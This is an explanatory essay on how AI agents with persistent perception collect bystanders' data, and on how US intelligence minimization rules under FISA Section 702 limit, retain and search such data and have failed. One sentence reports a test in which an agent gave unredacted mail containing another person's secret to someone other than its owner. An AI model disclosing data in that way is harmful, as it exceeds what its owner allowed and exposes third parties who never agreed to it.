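# How AI agents that watch, listen and read should handle data about bystanders

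## What these agents take in, and about whom

An AI agent is a software system that takes in information and carries out tasks for a user with some independence. The first chatbots worked on whatever the user typed or pasted. Many agents now have persistent perception, which means standing access to a camera, a microphone, a screen or a mailbox. Much of what they take in this way is about bystanders, people who have no agreement about that information with the user or with the provider (the company that supplies the agent and runs its servers). Most bystanders do not know that an agent is involved.

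An invented example shows what an agent can take in on an ordinary day. Ruth manages a housing office, and her agent works through her camera glasses and laptop and sorts her office mail. At the school gate, her son's seven-year-old classmate tells her that he is sleeping at his grandmother's because his father has moved out. The microphone in the glasses is on, and the boy's name is on his bag. At the bus stop, Ruth asks the agent which line to take. To answer her, the glasses send off a picture of the timetable that also shows a man in a courier's jacket coming out of an addiction clinic. At eleven, she asks the agent to fill in a form on her laptop. It works from pictures of the screen, which include an open chat where her colleague Tom has written that he will be away on Thursday for a scan and would rather the others didn't know. After lunch, a contractor's bookkeeper writes to Ruth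 in confidence that her employer bills the office for repairs nobody carried out. The agent reads the message before Ruth does.

By evening the agent has stored details of a child's family trouble, the time and place of a stranger's visit to a clinic, a colleague's medical appointment, and an accusation that could get the bookkeeper fired. Ruth asked for none of this information, but all of it came in through functions she had good reason to switch on.

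### Four channels

Bystanders can see a conventional camera or a phone raised to take a picture, but camera glasses look like ordinary glasses, and the wearer starts them with a word or a touch. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the small white recording light on one early model can't be seen in bright surroundings, and that people who have never encountered the device don't know what the light means. More people are becoming familiar with such glasses as sales grow. The manufacturer of Meta's glasses reported selling more than seven million pairs in 2025, according to *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026), an article in a student political review. Market figures in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) show that shipments of glasses without displays more than doubled in each half of 2025 compared with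 the same half of 2024.

An agent that listens has no camera lens for bystanders to notice. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) describes agents that listen to people talking to each other and help without joining in. At a family dinner, such an agent would notice that everyone favours a hike and fetch the weather forecast; in a medical consultation, it would pull up similar case histories while the patient describes her symptoms. Some overhearing agents listen all the time, and others wait for the user to press a button. The button protects bystanders less than it seems to, because an agent activated halfway through a conversation may need a rolling buffer of recent sound to make sense of the request. In that design, the microphone is already picking up the conversation before the user presses the button. Overhearing agents can also use hesitation and tone of voice, as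 well as words.

An agent that reads a screen can collect data about people who are nowhere near the user. To operate a phone or computer through its display, the agent takes a screenshot, acts, then takes another. Each screenshot includes whatever else is showing, such as Tom's chat message. *CAPED* (2026), which proposes a filter for phone screenshots before they leave the device, calls this "incidental visual privacy exposure". Some products take screenshots even when they have no task to perform. Microsoft's Recall, as *PerceptFence* (2026) describes it, saves one every few seconds as a searchable memory. In either case, Tom cannot tell from his side of the chat that his message has been captured.

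The sender of an email is the worst placed of the four, because she cannot know whether an agent reads the mailbox. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that people deliberately give personal agents their mail, calendars and documents because the work needs them. Unlike the courier, the bookkeeper chose to disclose something, but she disclosed it to Ruth. Her message is also about her employer, who has disclosed nothing. One mailbox can hold years of such messages. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a test in which an agent gave unredacted mail containing another person's secret to someone other than the agent's owner.

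### The path of the data

The courier's picture can go through five steps. The agent captures it when the glasses take the frame. The agent or the provider then keeps the picture or something made from it, such as a text record of who stood where. Weeks later, a search of the store brings it up, perhaps because Ruth asks when she last saw a courier. The agent then shares it by naming the man in a message or acting on the stored information about him. In the last step, an audit, somebody checks the record of the other four and, if the arrangements are good, can answer the courier when he asks what happened to his data.

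Each step needs its own safeguard. Deleting the picture after a day doesn't recall a message sent in the first hour, and a strict rule on sharing doesn't protect stored data from anyone who can search it. Capture also often involves a second party from the start. The campaign group Privacy International notes in *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* that many requests need more computing power than a personal device has, so data about other people on a user's phone may go to a company's servers for processing. In that case, Ruth has passed the courier's picture to her provider before deciding what to do with it.

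### What a model adds to a recorder

Dashcams and tape recorders also take in bystanders, and societies have lived with both. Smart glasses can also do nothing more than record. *From Seeing to Acting* (Zhang, Chen and Liu, 2026) ranks their capabilities in levels, from plain capture through perception on request, assistance that uses context, lasting memory and action, to coupling with robots. For bystanders, the levels above plain capture mean that an agent can also identify people, infer things about them, summarise, remember and act.

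Identification is the easiest to demonstrate. In 2024 two Harvard students combined Meta's glasses with a face search engine and public databases to find the names, workplaces, relatives and home addresses of strangers. They had to assemble the system themselves, using parts anyone could get. Collins recounts that they confirmed several of the results by approaching the people and talking to them.

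The evidence suggests that AI models sometimes infer personal traits from video much more accurately than people do, but often do not. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several vision-language models, which process images together with text, on 508 everyday videos from 58 people. The models and 60 human volunteers tried to infer traits such as the age, income and occupation of the person who made each video. The best model result for age was 88% correct, against 56% for the volunteers, and for occupation 77% against 30%. But the 77% covers only the few cases in which that model gave an occupation, since it answered "unknown" in 96.5% of them. Another model, which gave an occupation about three times in four, was right 35% of the time and did worse than the volunteers on age. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old, and the study's subjects were the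 people filming rather than bystanders. Wrong guesses matter for bystanders too, because a bystander is unlikely to get the chance to correct, for example, a false note in a stranger's stored data that he is in treatment for addiction.

Summarising a recording can expose the people on it. A ten-hour recording gives them some protection, because nobody will listen to it all. Zhu and Callison-Burch report that some wearable recorders already turn the day's transcripts into a summary and a to-do list. In such a summary, the boy's remark at the school gate is one short line that anyone can find. Once the agent stores that line in memory, it can turn up in other settings. If the memory store returns whatever is closest in meaning to the question, a question about Thursday's staffing will return Tom's scan. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) therefore recommends that stored information keep the limits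 of the setting it came from, and that the system enforce those limits at retrieval.

Some agents can also act on what they take in, for example by adding a meeting to a calendar or calling for help because they have classified a noise as an emergency. These actions can affect bystanders who never learn that there was a recording.

### Why the user's consent is not enough

Ruth accepted her provider's terms, which settles what the provider may do with her own data, within the law. She could not agree to those terms on Tom's behalf, so her acceptance does not cover his appointment. Consent has force when the person who bears the risk hears about it and can refuse, and none of the four people in Ruth's day was in that position. The courier, for example, could have refused only by staying off the street. The woman in CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* likewise said she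 "had no say" in what happened to her.

In *The Third-Party Privacy Problem*, Sella-Villa (2026) says this problem arises when a technology collects personal data from people who neither use a service nor take part in it. His example is a driverless taxi that registers a pedestrian as a person, tracks her for a moment and stores some of the data, which is later used to help train other taxis. He argues that most privacy laws are built around a one-to-one relationship that doesn't include the pedestrian. He avoids the word "bystander" because it suggests that the collection is an accident, when the taxi cannot drive safely without it. Some agents also need to collect such data to work. Glasses that describe a street have to take in the people on it, so their provider can foresee the collection even though no one is targeting a particular passer-by.

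Wang and colleagues surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 bystanders in China, using the same scenarios for both. The bystanders wanted more control over data sharing, and more requests for permission beforehand, than the wearers were willing to offer. In sensitive places, between 65% and 90% of the bystanders said they would do something to defend themselves. These answers concern imagined situations and come from one country, but they are evidence against letting even a considerate wearer decide for bystanders, because the two groups want different things and the gap widens where the stakes are higher. The obvious alternative is to ask everyone present, but Zhu and Callison-Burch list consent among several parties as an unsolved problem. Most present systems either refuse to record unless everyone agrees, or record by default and assume that anyone who objects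 will keep away.

The provider is the remaining candidate, and here there is some evidence from an older kind of device. Liu, Acs and Biczók (2025), in *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, studied what makers of video doorbells and security cameras promise to people who are not their customers. They gathered the privacy policies of about 100 brands by program and picked 20 for their market presence, their range of products, their activity in both the United States and the European Union, and the stability of their documents. They then read those policies by hand and marked each one "Yes", "Partial" or "No" on six points. Four of the points concern the scope of collection, the owner's control, storage and sharing, and compliance with the law. All 20 makers got a "Yes" on all four. The other two concern bystanders:

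| Does the policy ... | Yes | Partial | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| acknowledge that the device takes in bystanders' data? | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| offer bystanders notice and a way to object or seek redress? | 0 | 8 | 12 |

Even eleven is a generous count, because a policy could get a "Yes" for acknowledging bystanders while leaving the owner responsible for them. Google Nest got its "Yes" for a sentence that begins "You (not Nest) are responsible" and tells owners they may need to put up a notice or get their visitors' consent. Liu and colleagues print ten such clauses, seven of them from makers that got a "Yes". These clauses pass the duty to owners, who have no practical way to find everyone who walks past the door. The study covers large brands and English-language policies, and a policy shows what a company promises, which may be more or less than what it does. The study also doesn't directly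 examine agents, but a doorbell is an easier case than an agent because it has a fixed position and a limited view.

### Contextual integrity

If consent cannot separate proper from improper uses of a bystander's data, the most widely used alternative is contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum, now an information scientist at Cornell Tech, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). It holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the information was given. The theory describes a flow by its sender, recipient, subject (the person the information is about), type of information, and transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). When Tom tells Ruth about his scan, he is both sender and subject, Ruth is the recipient, the type is health information, and the principle is confidence between colleagues.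 If the agent then writes "Tom away Thursday (hospital)" in the shared staff calendar, the subject and type stay the same, but the norms of the original conversation do not cover this new flow because the recipients are the whole office and the information is no longer shared in confidence.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, also uses the theory to reject the claim that people in a public street have no privacy to lose. She argues that a video camera changes the transmission principle, because people on a street can normally see who sees them but can't see who is watching through a camera. She is equally firm that privacy does not mean stopping information, since much of it should flow, as when Ruth needs to know that Tom will be away.

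The 2025 paper *What's Privacy Good for?* objects that the theory leaves out information inferred from other data and that, because it relies on existing norms, it cannot fault a harmful practice once everyone is used to it. The first objection goes a little too far. Nissenbaum says the theory can deal with inferred facts by checking whether the norms for the original data are good enough for what someone derives from it. She worries instead about raw signals, such as mouse clicks and bare coordinates, which have no meaning that a norm could apply to. Agents mostly produce sentences about people, which do have meaning that norms can apply to.

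The second objection, that being recorded may come to count as normal if everybody wears camera glasses, is harder to answer. Nissenbaum's definition requires norms to be legitimate, which she ties to the purposes a setting serves, so habit alone should not be enough. But people disagree about purposes too. Habit has not settled the matter yet. In a French survey from January 2026, cited in a leaflet by the Polish data protection authority UODO, 67% of respondents called smart glasses a threat to privacy. For agents in general, there may be no settled norm to consult. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether to adapt the theory or replace it, since one instruction can send an agent through several settings at once. The five-part description of a flow is useful whichever side is right, because it shows what changed between Tom's message and the calendar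 entry.

### Two uses of one word

Two bodies of rules on such data have nearly the same name. Data minimisation is a principle of European data protection law under which an organisation may process only the personal data necessary for a stated purpose. Applied to Ruth's morning, the test is whether the agent needed the clinic door to read a bus timetable. Minimization procedures come from American intelligence law. They are binding rules on how an agency acquires, keeps, searches and passes on information about people it was not allowed to target. An agency that intercepts a foreigner's calls also intercepts whoever is on the other end of the line, so the procedures are written on the assumption that some of this information will come in. Most of their detail concerns what may happen to it afterwards.

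## How intelligence agencies limit data on people they did not target

### Switching off, or keeping and restricting

The older of two American models of minimization comes from police work. Under the Wiretap Act of 1968, a judge can let officers listen to a suspect's telephone line for up to 30 days, but they must keep the interception of conversations outside the judge's order to a minimum. In practice, an officer listens to the start of a call. In a drug investigation, if the suspect's mother has called about her health, the officer stops listening and checks back occasionally in case the conversation turns to drugs. Officers can meet this duty even when they intercept many irrelevant calls. In Scott v. United States (1978), federal agents had intercepted practically every call on one line for a month, although only 40% of the calls concerned drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the tap, partly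 because many of the other calls were very short or so guarded that the agents could not tell what they were about.

Foreign intelligence agencies use the other model, which Congress gave a legal basis in the same year with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). An agency records and stores what its target sends and receives, then limits who may read it, how long it is kept and what may be shared.

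This second model prevailed in intelligence work for practical reasons. An officer can switch off at the right moment only if he understands the call as it happens. Foreign languages and codes prevent that, and even the Wiretap Act lets officers record first and minimise later when no interpreter is at hand. Intelligence staff also often can't tell what matters until they learn more. The FBI's *Minimization Procedures Used by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2024) therefore let employees go back to material that colleagues have already read and dismissed. Email arrives complete, so nobody can stop collecting it partway through, as they could with a call. There are also too many targets for anyone to listen live. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025 under the largest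 such programme. As a result, people like the mother with the bad knee lose privacy. Police officers would have missed most of what she said, but an intelligence agency may store it for years, and her privacy then depends on everyone with access following the rules.

### What the statute requires

That programme operates under Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008. The section lets agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American providers without a court order for each target. Its minimization procedures protect "US persons", who are broadly US citizens, permanent residents and US companies. Unless it has reason to think otherwise, an agency presumes that anyone known to be in the United States is a US person and that anyone abroad, or whose location is unknown, is not. Agencies use the term "incidental collection" for obtaining Americans' messages along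 with a foreigner's.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) quotes the statutory definition of minimization procedures. They must be specific rules, suited to the purpose and technique of the surveillance, that minimize the collection and storage of non-public information about U.S. persons who have not consented, and that prohibit sharing it. These requirements apply only as far as is "consistent with the need of the United States" for foreign intelligence. Agencies may not share information that is not foreign intelligence in a form that identifies a U.S. person, unless that person consents or the person's identity is necessary to understand foreign intelligence. Despite these limits, agencies may keep evidence of a crime and share it for law enforcement.

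Much therefore depends on what counts as foreign intelligence, and the test is stricter for U.S. persons than for foreigners. Information about a foreigner qualifies if it "relates to" the country's ability to protect itself against dangers such as attack, terrorism, spying or the international drug trade. Information about a U.S. person must be "necessary to" that ability. The same sentence in an email can therefore qualify as information about the foreigner who received it but not as information about the American who wrote it.

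### One email on its way in

Suppose Ellen, an engineer in Ohio, writes to a purchasing manager abroad whom she met at a trade fair. He has asked her about pumps that could also be used in a weapons programme. She replies that her firm can't export them without a licence, and names another American supplier that might be less careful. She also tells him that her sister is in hospital with depression.

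The manager is a target of the National Security Agency (NSA). An analyst had to explain in writing, using facts specific to him, why he was likely to have or communicate foreign intelligence on a subject the court had approved. The agency then entered his email address as a "selector", an identifier for which it collects messages. No judge approved the choice, but Justice Department lawyers review every targeting decision afterwards. The analyst could not have chosen Ellen, because the law forbids targeting anyone known to be in the United States, or an American anywhere. It also forbids targeting the manager as a way of reading Ellen's mail.

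The manager's email provider hands over messages to and from that address. Ellen's message arrives whole, including the lines about her sister. The law bars agencies from collecting some messages, including any whose sender and recipients are all known to be in the United States. Agencies also may not deliberately collect a message between two other people that only mentions a target. The NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) requires staff to destroy such a message as soon as they recognise it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court treats the targeting rules as the means of minimising acquisition. Those rules reduce the number of people like Ellen whose mail is collected, but they don't separate what she wrote about her sister's illness from what she wrote about the pumps.

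The email is now raw, or unminimized, data. Raw data is in much the same form as when the agency acquired it, or has been processed only enough for someone to evaluate it. Under the FBI procedures, a word-for-word translation is still raw. The email stops being raw when the FBI determines that it reasonably appears to be foreign intelligence, to be needed for understanding foreign intelligence, or to be evidence of a crime. The FBI must mark which items its staff have reviewed and what they decided, and must record who has opened the data. At the NSA, raw traffic must be labelled and kept in authorised stores that only trained people can open. Automatic sorting and labelling there count only as processing. A program goes beyond processing when it shows information to a person, or when it produces information and uses it in an analysis without a person looking.

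The NSA may pass raw data to the FBI, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), each of which has its own procedures. The FBI may generally add Ellen's email to its analytic stores only if the manager is relevant to a full national security investigation that is already open. Even with that limit, all four agencies may hold the complete email before anyone has assessed any of its contents.

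### How long the agencies keep it

The limits at the NSA and the FBI depend on what a reviewer has decided. The periods below start when the yearly certification that authorised the collection expires.

| State of the message | NSA | FBI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reviewed it | 5 years | 5 years |
| Someone has reviewed it and found nothing that qualifies | Destroy at once if it concerns a U.S. person and is clearly irrelevant; otherwise 5 years | Full access for 10 years, restricted access until 15, then destroy |
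| It qualifies as foreign intelligence | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

The official overview *Minimizing United States Person Information* gives five years as the general limit on how long all four agencies can keep unreviewed material. Senior officials can extend the periods in writing, and at the FBI an extension beyond 15 years also needs the court's approval. When the court examined revised procedures in March 2025, the few changes it described did not alter the NSA or FBI periods. The court's March 2026 order is still secret, so the public can't check whether those periods have changed since.

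The starting date makes the limits longer than they look. The 2025 certifications took effect in late March for up to twelve months. If Ellen wrote in the first week and nobody opened her email, it could stay until March 2031, almost six years after she sent it. If an FBI analyst opened it and found nothing useful, it could stay until 2041. So at the FBI, reading a message and finding it useless triples the limit. The reason is that a later reader may see what an earlier one missed, which was also the argument for the second model. The NSA's rule for Americans' messages looks stricter, but it requires analysts to destroy only what is "clearly" irrelevant, so an analyst who isn't certain can leave the message in the store.

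Encryption can also lengthen the retention period. Both agencies may keep a message that appears to be encrypted for as long as they are working on it or using it to break codes. At the NSA, the five-year period then starts on the day the message is decrypted. Lawsuits can also suspend destruction. The NSA must then restrict the preserved material to staff working on the case, and destroy it once the Justice Department gives notice that the duty to preserve it has ended.

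### When the collection was a mistake

If the manager had moved to Chicago a week before Ellen wrote, the NSA would have collected her message without authority. Once it learned where he was, it would have to stop collecting from him without delay and treat what it had gathered since his arrival as domestic communications. It would have to destroy those promptly. Its director could make an exception for an individual message by deciding in writing that the manager had been a proper target and that the message contained significant foreign intelligence, evidence of a crime, information about an imminent threat of serious harm, or something needed to assess a weakness in government communications security.

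The NSA procedures also set deadlines for when the Justice Department doubts that there were good grounds for choosing a target. The agency has ten business days to begin tracing everything the selector brought in, along with the reports based on it. Within 90 days of the notice, it must finish entering the material on a Master Purge List, which restricts further use. If the department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) conclude that the choice was improper, the agency has 30 more days to destroy the material and to revise or recall the reports. Recipients of a recall notice may no longer use the information for any purpose. The court must be told if the agency misses a deadline.

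Deleting the working copy of an email does not remove it from backup tapes. The FBI must destroy every copy, paper or electronic, that ordinary users can reach. It may keep backups that only administrators can open until they are routinely destroyed. If it restores a system from one of these backups, it must make sure the deleted email does not come back.

### Searching the store

Most people who read Ellen's email will find it through a query, which uses a term to search data already collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court sets out a three-part test that nearly all queries must meet. The person searching must intend to retrieve foreign intelligence, have specific facts that make it reasonably likely the search will find some, and frame the search so that it doesn't bring up other material unnecessarily. An agent who searches because he wonders whether a neighbour has foreign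 friends fails the first two parts, and one who types in a common surname with no other limit probably fails the third.

Searching for Ellen by name is a U.S.-person query, which the court describes as a further intrusion into the privacy of someone who was never a target. An FBI employee must first write down the facts that justify the search and get approval from a lawyer or supervisor, unless the search could help avert a threat to life or serious bodily harm. At the NSA, the general counsel's office must approve the term before anyone uses it to search the contents of messages. The CIA and NCTC require a written statement of facts. Each agency must record every such term, and the Justice Department later reviews every U.S.-person query at the FBI, the NSA and the CIA. The FBI may not run a search solely to find evidence of ordinary crime, except in a few circumstances.

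These extra steps depend on the search term. Ellen's email will also come up in a search for the manager, which needs no special approval because he is a foreigner. The query rules therefore protect her well from people searching for her, but much less if they find her while searching for him.

### Lawyers, doctors and the clergy

Suppose Ellen had been a lawyer and the manager her client. The NSA procedures require staff to destroy a message between lawyer and client if it contains neither foreign intelligence nor evidence of a crime, even if its contents aren't legally privileged. If it appears to contain either, the analyst must take it to the agency's general counsel. Staff must keep privileged information about a criminal charge in the United States separate from other material.

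The FBI works alongside prosecutors, so it needs a stronger barrier. Once it knows that a target faces a federal charge, a team with no part in the prosecution must be the first to read newly collected messages. When the FBI finds a privileged message, it sends the original to the Justice Department, which has it sealed with the court. The FBI also destroys the other copies that ordinary users can access. Anyone who later opens material from the same collection sees a warning that it contained messages between lawyer and client. The version of these rules that the court examined in 2025 also covers expert witnesses hired by the defence.

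No comparable barrier protects what people tell a doctor, a priest or a reporter. The FBI classes this as sensitive information, along with sexual life, political activity, study and anything concerning American children, and asks staff to take "particular care" with it. Staff may use sensitive information in a report only if it meets the usual test of being foreign intelligence, necessary for understanding foreign intelligence, or evidence of a crime. Ellen's lines about her sister should therefore never reach a report, but the FBI may still keep them in the store, where authorised staff can read them for ten years.

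### Taking out the names

An analyst eventually reads the email and decides that the part about the pumps is foreign intelligence. The analyst then masks the identities, replacing each American name with a general term, before the agency disseminates the information to people outside the group allowed to hold the raw data. The analyst might write that a U.S. person told the manager that one U.S. company would not supply the pumps without a licence but that another might. Companies are U.S. persons too, so the analyst masks both firms' names as well as Ellen's.

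Under the NSA procedures, a report may name Ellen only to a recipient who needs her identity for official duties, and only if at least one of several further conditions is met. These include that she has consented, that the information is publicly available, that her name is needed to understand the intelligence or judge its importance, that she may be a foreign agent or the target of one, or that the information appears to be evidence of a crime. A reader can request a name that was masked in a report, and the NSA may release it only under the same conditions.

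To mask a name, an agency must replace it with wording that does not let the reader reasonably connect the information with an identifiable person. "An Ohio engineer who met the manager at a trade fair" contains no name, but it might identify Ellen to anyone in her trade. Masking changes only the report. The raw email still contains every name, and the FBI procedures require names that appear to be foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime to remain searchable.

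The same masking rules apply when the NSA sends a finished report to a foreign government. The NSA may also lend a foreign government raw material that the agency can't translate or decode itself. That government may use the material only to translate or decode it, and may not make a permanent record of the people in it.

### Crime and danger to life

Ellen's remark about the less careful supplier may be evidence of an export offence. If so, the agencies can pass it to law enforcement even if it has no intelligence value. Under the general rule, the offence need not be serious or related to the reason for the surveillance. If Ellen had mentioned paying her builder in cash so he could avoid tax, the agencies could pass that to the police too. Prosecutors need advance permission from the Attorney General to use the information in a criminal case. Without the exception for evidence of crime,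 officials would have to ignore crimes they had already come across. The exception also means that evidence against Ellen can come from a programme that was aimed at foreigners and required no warrant against her.

The exceptions for danger are more closely tied to the harm. If someone's life is in immediate danger and there is no time to amend the rules, the NSA or the FBI may depart from them but must report the departure so that the court learns of it. The FBI may also share information with people outside government. If Ellen had written that a former colleague was planning to set fire to the plant, the FBI could warn the plant's owners. It should leave out the names of U.S. persons where practicable, unless the owners need them to prevent the harm. It must report the disclosure within ten business days to the Justice Department, which tells the court.

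### Who approves and reviews the rules

The Attorney General adopts the procedures in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence agencies. Together they certify to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) what kinds of foreign intelligence they want to collect over the coming year. In 2025, the renewed certifications covered international terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and foreign governments (ODNI, 2025). The court checks the certifications and procedures against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. If it finds a fault, the government must correct it within 30 days or else stop the collection, or not begin it.

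Ellen has no lawyer at this review and doesn't know it is happening. The court can appoint outside advisers, called amici curiae, to test the government's case, and it named two in January 2025. They did not object to that year's wording changes. ODNI gave the classified opinion and procedures to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a government watchdog that can recommend changes but can't impose them. The 2025 revision of the rules on lawyers' messages followed one of the board's recommendations.

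The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court sometimes rejects an agency's procedures. In February 2025 it rejected those for a new certification on drug trafficking, which would let the NSA target foreigners who had no tie to a foreign power but were likely to communicate about the trade. The court expected much of what they wrote to be irrelevant and to involve Americans. The procedures did not state that information about a U.S. person must be "necessary", and gave staff no guidance on how to decide whether it was. ODNI records that the court approved the certification in April. The court acknowledged that it had approved the same vague wording for the other certifications, and it did so again in March 2025 because their targets were less likely to bring in irrelevant material involving Americans. The court therefore considers how many bystanders the collection will affect as well as the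 wording of the rule.

Nobody has to tell Ellen about this unless the government plans to use the information against her in a legal proceeding. The Justice Department, ODNI and the agencies' own inspectors carry out day-to-day checks and have found serious violations over the years.

### The law since June 2026

Section 702 lapsed at the end of 12 June 2026 under a built-in expiry date. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had expected this to be the law's first meaningful lapse, after a very brief one in 2024. Renewal failed after the law lost most of its Democratic support over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to lead ODNI temporarily (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

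Collection has continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps every existing order in force until it expires. The court approved a year's collection in March 2026, so Sledge gives the end date as 17 March 2027. Until then, providers must keep handing over messages, they remain protected from lawsuits for doing so, and the court continues to supervise. After that, if Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. It would have to show probable cause that Ellen's correspondent was a foreign power or the agent of one before it could collect his mail from an American provider.

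The current order is in dispute. In a letter to colleagues, Senator Ron Wyden (2026) wrote that the court's opinion of 17 March describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans. The heads of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked the administration to publish the opinion by 15 May, but the administration refused. Wyden has long criticised the programme. He put the details in a classified letter, so outsiders can't yet assess his claim.

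By early December Congress had not settled the matter. Members of both parties want to restore the law before the newly elected Congress takes office, and *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach it to the yearly defence bill. On 12 November more than 25 civil society groups wrote to oppose that plan and to call for agencies to obtain a warrant or other court order before searching the store for Americans' private messages. The Congressional Research Service outlines a requirement of this kind for searches that use an American's name or address. Under that rule, an agent would need a judge's permission to search for Ellen, but he could still find her email without a warrant by searching for the manager.

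## How those rules failed and what repaired them

Since 2008, agencies have broken the rules that protect people like Ellen. They collected messages that the law barred them from collecting, searched for Americans without good reason, used software that searched too widely by default, and overlooked one kind of search. Some of these faults lasted for years before anyone fixed them.

The agencies have done much better at choosing targets. *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by staff at the watchdog PCLOB, puts the NSA's compliance with its targeting rules at 99.82% or better from 2021 through 2024, and the FBI's at 99.96% or better. The serious failures concerned other people's messages collected while monitoring the targets, and what agency staff later did with them.

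### Messages the NSA could not separate

Most Section 702 material comes from companies that run email and messaging services. The NSA also takes some from the internet's backbone, the high-capacity links between networks. This is called upstream collection. At the manager's email provider, Ellen's message is a single item, but data on the backbone travels in units that can bundle several messages together, as when someone opens a mailbox and a screenful of emails arrives at once. The NSA's equipment couldn't split these bundles. If one message in a bundle was to or from a target, or mentioned his address, the agency took them all, including any between two people in Ohio.

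The government explained this to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 2011, after judges had approved upstream collection for several years without knowing it. NSA staff reviewed a sample of about 50,000 items by hand, and from the results the court estimated that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. That October, the court ruled that the minimization procedures for this material did not satisfy the statute or the Fourth Amendment. The judge accepted that the equipment would pick up some domestic messages, but objected that the NSA did too little to find and restrict them and kept the bundles for five years. By the end of November the court had approved stricter rules. Staff had to store the riskiest bundles separately, the NSA could keep upstream material for only two years, and nobody could search it for an American.

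The equipment went on collecting bundles as before, so the repair depended on analysts obeying the new limits.

### Searches that broke the rules

Analysts often broke the rules. In October 2016 the government told the court that NSA staff had been searching upstream material for Americans much more often than it had disclosed. The agency's internal reviewers had already found the problem, and the judge blamed the delay in reporting it on an institutional "lack of candor". The NSA attributed most of the violations to human error. But some of its search tools covered several data stores at once and included upstream material unless the analyst opted out. In April 2017 the court said that requiring analysts to opt in would have helped them comply.

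The NSA then solved much of the problem by collecting less. In 2017 it stopped "abouts" collection, which took in messages that only mention a target, and promised to delete most of the upstream internet data it already held. Congress banned the practice in 2018 but left the government a way to restart it. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act removed that option in 2024, and the government told PCLOB that it has not resumed the practice. This repair was more reliable than the one in 2011 because an analyst who forgets the rules can't retrieve a message the agency never collected.

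The FBI had a bigger problem with searches, partly because its staff ran so many. Its "batch job" tool runs a long list of terms with one written justification. This is useful when, for example, soldiers find a terrorist's phone on a battlefield and an analyst needs to check fifty contacts. Every term still has to meet the query standard on its own, but staff often used one reason to justify searching for everybody on the list. Over a few days in March 2017, the FBI searched for more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to its own buildings and systems, against the advice of its general counsel's office. In October 2018 the court also found that the FBI was not recording which of its search terms belonged to Americans, although a law passed that January required it to. An appeals court upheld that finding in 2019.

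More violations became public when the government released two court opinions in May and July 2023. The court called the violations "persistent and widespread". The encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* reports more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022. Staff searched for Black Lives Matter protesters, people who took part in the attack on the Capitol, journalists, crime victims and members of Congress. In one batch, an analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and Justice Department reviewers later found that eight of the identifiers had sufficient foreign ties. In 2022 an employee searched for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a local police chief.

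The total of 278,000 overstates how many separate bad decisions staff made. Under the counting rule PCLOB describes, one unjustified term makes the whole batch noncompliant, so a list of fifty phone numbers with two bad ones counts as fifty violations. Auditors also traced many incidents to staff who misunderstood the standard. But in the donors' case the rule gave a nearly accurate count, because almost none of those searches had grounds. It makes no difference to a donor whether the analyst meant harm or misread the guidance.

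### A setting that searched everything

Many FBI employees searched Section 702 data without meaning to. Staff often use one system to search many collections at once, and until the summer of 2021 it included raw Section 702 data unless the employee opted out. The FBI chose this default so that staff would not miss anything relevant. An employee whose reason for looking somebody up was ordinary but did not meet the stricter intelligence standard could break the rules by leaving the setting unchanged. The court had criticised the same kind of default at the NSA four years earlier.

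The FBI then reversed the setting, so that staff had to opt in. It had recorded 3,171,012 queries for U.S. persons between January and June 2021, and it recorded 223,041 in the rest of the year, a drop of 93%. The new default was only one possible cause of the drop. Almost all of the first figure came from several very large batches that one user ran to find possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat. In June 2021, the FBI had also begun to require a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 terms or more. Figures for searches about foreigners might have helped to isolate the effect of the setting, but the FBI told PCLOB that it could not reconstruct them after shutting down a critical system and losing staff.

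The default must have caused some of the improper searches, because people who never open the intelligence store can't search it by accident. It is now impossible to say how many. Congress made the opt-in setting compulsory in the 2024 act.

### Reasons and permission

Once employees had to choose to search the store, the FBI could ask them why. From 2021 it required them to write a reason for a U.S.-person query, but only after they had run the search and before they read any messages. They could look at metadata, such as who had written to whom and when, without giving a reason. An employee could learn that Ellen had been in touch with a foreign target and only then explain why he had expected to find something. In September 2023 the FBI began requiring the written reason before the search, and the requirement now covers metadata as well. PCLOB thinks writing the reason first probably makes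 staff check the standard earlier and drop searches that don't meet it. The reason also gives auditors a record of what the employee knew before he saw the results.

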